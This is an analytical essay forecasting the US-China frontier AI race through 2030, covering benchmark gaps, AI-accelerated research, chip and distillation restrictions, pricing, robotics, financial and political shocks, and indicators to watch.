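Forecasters have often treated one striking release as a lasting change. In mid-2025, Artificial Analysis' *State of AI China Q2 2025 Highlights* put the American lead at under three months, down from more than a year. This was about right for the tests it used, but the ECI has never shown a gap that small. After Kimi K3 came out, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Raschka's December figure of 93 days suggests that this was premature.

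Estimates in the other direction also have a mixed record. In May 2026 Amodei said that China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) contrasts that estimate with the release of Kimi K3 ten weeks later. Kimi K3 completed the simulated company network in one of ten attempts, about three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. But the best American models succeeded in six or seven of ten attempts in the same tests. Amodei's range was therefore too long for a first success but may still be right for reliable attacks.

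State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* predicts that a Chinese lab will overtake the American labs on a major leaderboard. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at building web pages on Arena, a site that ranks models. Kimi K3 ranked third on Artificial Analysis' overall index, so the prediction has come true for that skill but not for general ability.

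Johnson expected Beijing to set more prescriptive targets for compute, model capability and the use of agents. The industry ministry's October 2026 software plan did set a target for agents, but no published national target specifies how capable a Chinese model must be.

In July 2026 scaling01 extended recent trends on the two indexes and got opposite results. Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027 on Artificial Analysis' index but would never catch up on the ECI. If the ECI trend continued, Chinese models would reach Mythos Preview's estimated score around March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced that model. Moonshot's models would reach it by late December 2026 if the company's own trend continued.

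Those trends depend on Chinese labs keeping the same access to chips and to American models, and both have since become harder to get. The Business Times reports that Z.ai missed its November date for GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion parameters, and may not release it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warns of a gap of up to nine months.

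### If AI speeds up AI research

Suppose an American lab is four months ahead of a Chinese one, and AI doubles the speed of a lab's research once it reaches a certain level. In the four months after the American lab reaches that level, it makes eight months' worth of progress at the old pace, so the gap in ability has doubled by the time the Chinese lab gets there. If the Chinese lab then doubles its speed too, the gap stops growing.

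However, AI researchers need chips to run on and to test their ideas. If a shortage of chips limits the Chinese lab's speed-up to 1.3 times, the gap a year later is:

8 + 12 × (2 − 1.3) = 16.4 months' worth of progress

The Chinese lab would then be where the American lab had been about eight months earlier (16.4 ÷ 2), and it would need more than a year to reach the American lab's current position (16.4 ÷ 1.3). The American lab's early advantage in compute would have led to a growing lead in ability.

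If AI does not speed up research much, following is easier than leading. The follower knows which ideas worked, reads the leader's papers and learns from its products. If this lets it progress 1.5 times as fast, it gains half a month on the leader each month and closes a four-month gap in eight months. Once the gap has closed, customers have little reason to choose one model over another for its ability, and the country that uses AI more widely gains more from it.

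So far, leads have not compounded. Epoch AI finds that GPT-4 held first place for about a year after March 2023, while no later model has led for much more than three months. Other American labs ended most of those leads, so this is weaker evidence about China. Epoch AI also finds that the frontier has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, whereas a strong feedback effect should make the line curve upwards.

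There is one possible sign of faster progress. In early 2026, open models trailed closed models by an average of 8 points, or nearly seven months of progress at that rate, yet the measured lag was only four months. Either the frontier rose unusually fast in those months, or a few large releases distorted the average.

### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind report

OpenAI published the most detailed figures in November 2026, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. In October, its agents completed without help an estimated 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

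With a success rate of 46%, research could go at most 1.85 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.54), even if it consisted entirely of such tasks and checking the results took no time. If researchers also spend half their time waiting for experiments, the limit falls to about 1.3 times (1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.54)). The true figure may be lower, because the estimate covers only tasks that researchers chose to hand over. Still, the success rate doubled in seven months, and OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

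The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. MiniMax's revenue for the first half of 2026 would have paid for about 390 researchers to use AI at that rate for those six months. OpenAI's costs are lower than its list prices, but a lab with few chips would still struggle to match its researchers' AI use.

Google DeepMind has given two different accounts of whether AI is speeding up its AI progress. In October it reported no significant speed-up, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company attributed the unusually high score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and organisational investment. But on 29 November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its senior leaders, called recursive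 self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026).

The October account deserves more weight because it rests on measurements, while Kavukcuoglu was speaking in an interview and had a product to promote. Both accounts could be true if AI now does much of the work but each improvement takes more work than the last. The evidence from both companies fits a modest speed-up in late 2026 that could become large within two or three years.

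### A widening American lead

The American lead would grow if research automation keeps improving and Chinese labs cannot get enough chips to keep up. American companies' efforts to stop distillation could also widen the lead. Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's answers, which spares a lab much of the research needed to find out what works. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) names DeepSeek and Z.ai among the affected labs. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access* says these companies have long relied on distillation and foreign chips.

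How much distillation contributed to China's progress is uncertain. American agencies have accused six Chinese companies of it, but Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* that analysts also credit more efficient methods. The crackdown is a partial test, since a sharp slowdown in Chinese progress in 2027 would mean that distillation probably mattered a lot. The new limits on renting chips will make the result harder to interpret, however. GLM-5.4, which Z.ai released in November, partly supports the efficiency explanation. It has 750 billion parameters, and Z.ai says it matches models three or four times its size.

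China's ageing would make little difference to this outcome before 2030, because frontier labs need few specialists. American investors matter much more, because OpenAI needs them to cover years of losses before automated research can pay for itself.

### Near parity, with cheap Chinese models in use worldwide

If automation speeds up research only modestly, Chinese labs could stay a few months behind and win customers on price. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla found Chinese open models four months behind and drastically cheaper. Mozilla's technology chief, Raffi Krikorian, told Axios that cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost as little as one-fiftieth as much. A company that moved 90% of its work to a model at one-fiftieth the price and kept the rest on the expensive one would cut its bill by about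 88% (0.10 + 0.90 ÷ 50 = 11.8% of the old bill).

American labs can cut prices too. On Artificial Analysis' tests, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored well above every Chinese model and within 4 points of Claude Opus 5.5, at about an eighth of Opus's cost. Distrust also limits the Chinese labs' market. Jin and colleagues found that American and Chinese researchers use Chinese open models at similar rates, but that American patents hardly ever mention them. Companies may be using the models without saying so, or their lawyers may be advising against using them.

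In this outcome, China's ageing population is a reason to want cheap AI, since a care home or small factory cannot afford the best American model even where it is available. Weak spending at home would also push Chinese labs to find customers abroad. This would be the most uncomfortable outcome for American investors short of a crash, because their companies could still have the best models but be unable to charge enough to pay for the data centres. The main obstacle on the Chinese side is Beijing's proposed control over exports of AI models.

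### Chinese leadership in embodied AI

China could lead in robots while remaining behind in language models. It already installs far more industrial robots than any other country, and its many parts suppliers let a robot maker test and change a design quickly. Training robots requires recordings of physical work, which labs cannot collect from the internet as they did with text. A country with more robots at work can gather more of this data, use it to improve its robots, and sell more of them.

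Ageing helps China most in robotics, because scarcer workers give employers a reason to buy machines. But demand from employers will not make unreliable robots reliable. If reliability turns out to require a much better general AI model, American labs might supply it, and Chinese robots could then run American software if both governments allowed it.

American investors would need to be more patient with robot makers than with chatbot companies. A chatbot can reach millions of users within weeks, but a robot maker has to pay for factories, repairs and safety tests before it sells many machines. Chinese robot makers face the same costs, and their investors also became more cautious in late 2026, but local governments may keep some of these companies in business for longer.

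### A financial or political shock

After the fall in share prices in autumn 2026, a sudden cut in American AI spending is easy to imagine. Existing data centres would keep running, but the growth that the frontier labs depend on would stop. If compute in both countries would otherwise double every nine months, a one-year halt in the United States alone would leave it with about 40% of the compute it would have had (2^(-12/9)). Its lead over China would shrink from about seven to one to less than three to one. The real effect would be smaller, because a complete halt is unlikely and a memory shortage would probably keep China's compute from growing that fast.

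The political risks in the United States come from voters' anger about jobs and power bills, and from the new Congress that takes office in January 2027. A serious accident could turn that anger into strict limits on AI training. A war or blockade around Taiwan would also badly hurt American labs, because TSMC makes most of their advanced chips there.

In China, a shock is more likely to start with the state. Another crackdown like the one from 2020 to 2022 could reach every major lab at once, and the Party congress due in 2027 will raise the question of who might succeed Xi. State investors could keep funding AI after private investors had left, which gives China some protection from a market panic. Population ageing is slowly weakening that protection as pensions and care take more of local governments' money, but the strain will be much greater in the 2030s than by 2028.

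The most likely outcome through 2028 is a mixture of the first two, with American labs roughly four to nine months ahead and cheap Chinese models widely used. The evidence for a large research speed-up is still too weak to predict a runaway lead, and the new American restrictions make full parity less likely than it looked in July.

### Signs to look for by 2028 and 2030

| Outcome | By the end of 2028 | By the end of 2030 |
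|---|---|---|
| Widening American lead | Chinese models more than 9 months behind on the ECI for a full year; the frontier rising by over 28 points a year | Chinese models more than 18 months behind |
| Near parity | Chinese models no more than 4 months behind, including on private tests; Chinese labs' revenue at least a quarter of OpenAI's and Anthropic's | A Chinese model first on a broad index for three months; revenue at least half |
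| Chinese lead in embodied AI | At least half of new humanoids going to factories and warehouses, up from 18% in early 2026 | Chinese makers shipping over 500,000 humanoids a year, mostly for paid work |
| American financial shock | The four largest hyperscalers investing less than $105 billion in a quarter, half the level of late 2026 | Investment still below its 2026 level |
| Political shock in either country | A government order that stops several labs' training or releases for six months | The restrictions still in force |

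The thresholds are rough, and more than one outcome can happen at once. The first two need a consistent index because a new set of tests can move the gap a long way in a day, as the October change showed. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* now tracks both countries on a continuous scale, which makes comparisons over several years easier. A rise of 28 ECI points a year would be twice the recent trend and a strong sign that AI was speeding up research, unless spending on compute had also jumped.

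Some evidence will arrive much sooner. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, so at its usual pace its next major model is due around January 2027. If that model doesn't come until July 2027, or if GLM-5.5 still hasn't been released by that spring, the restrictions are probably working. OpenAI's deadline for an automated AI researcher is March 2028, and by then it will be clear whether its agents' success rate has kept growing.
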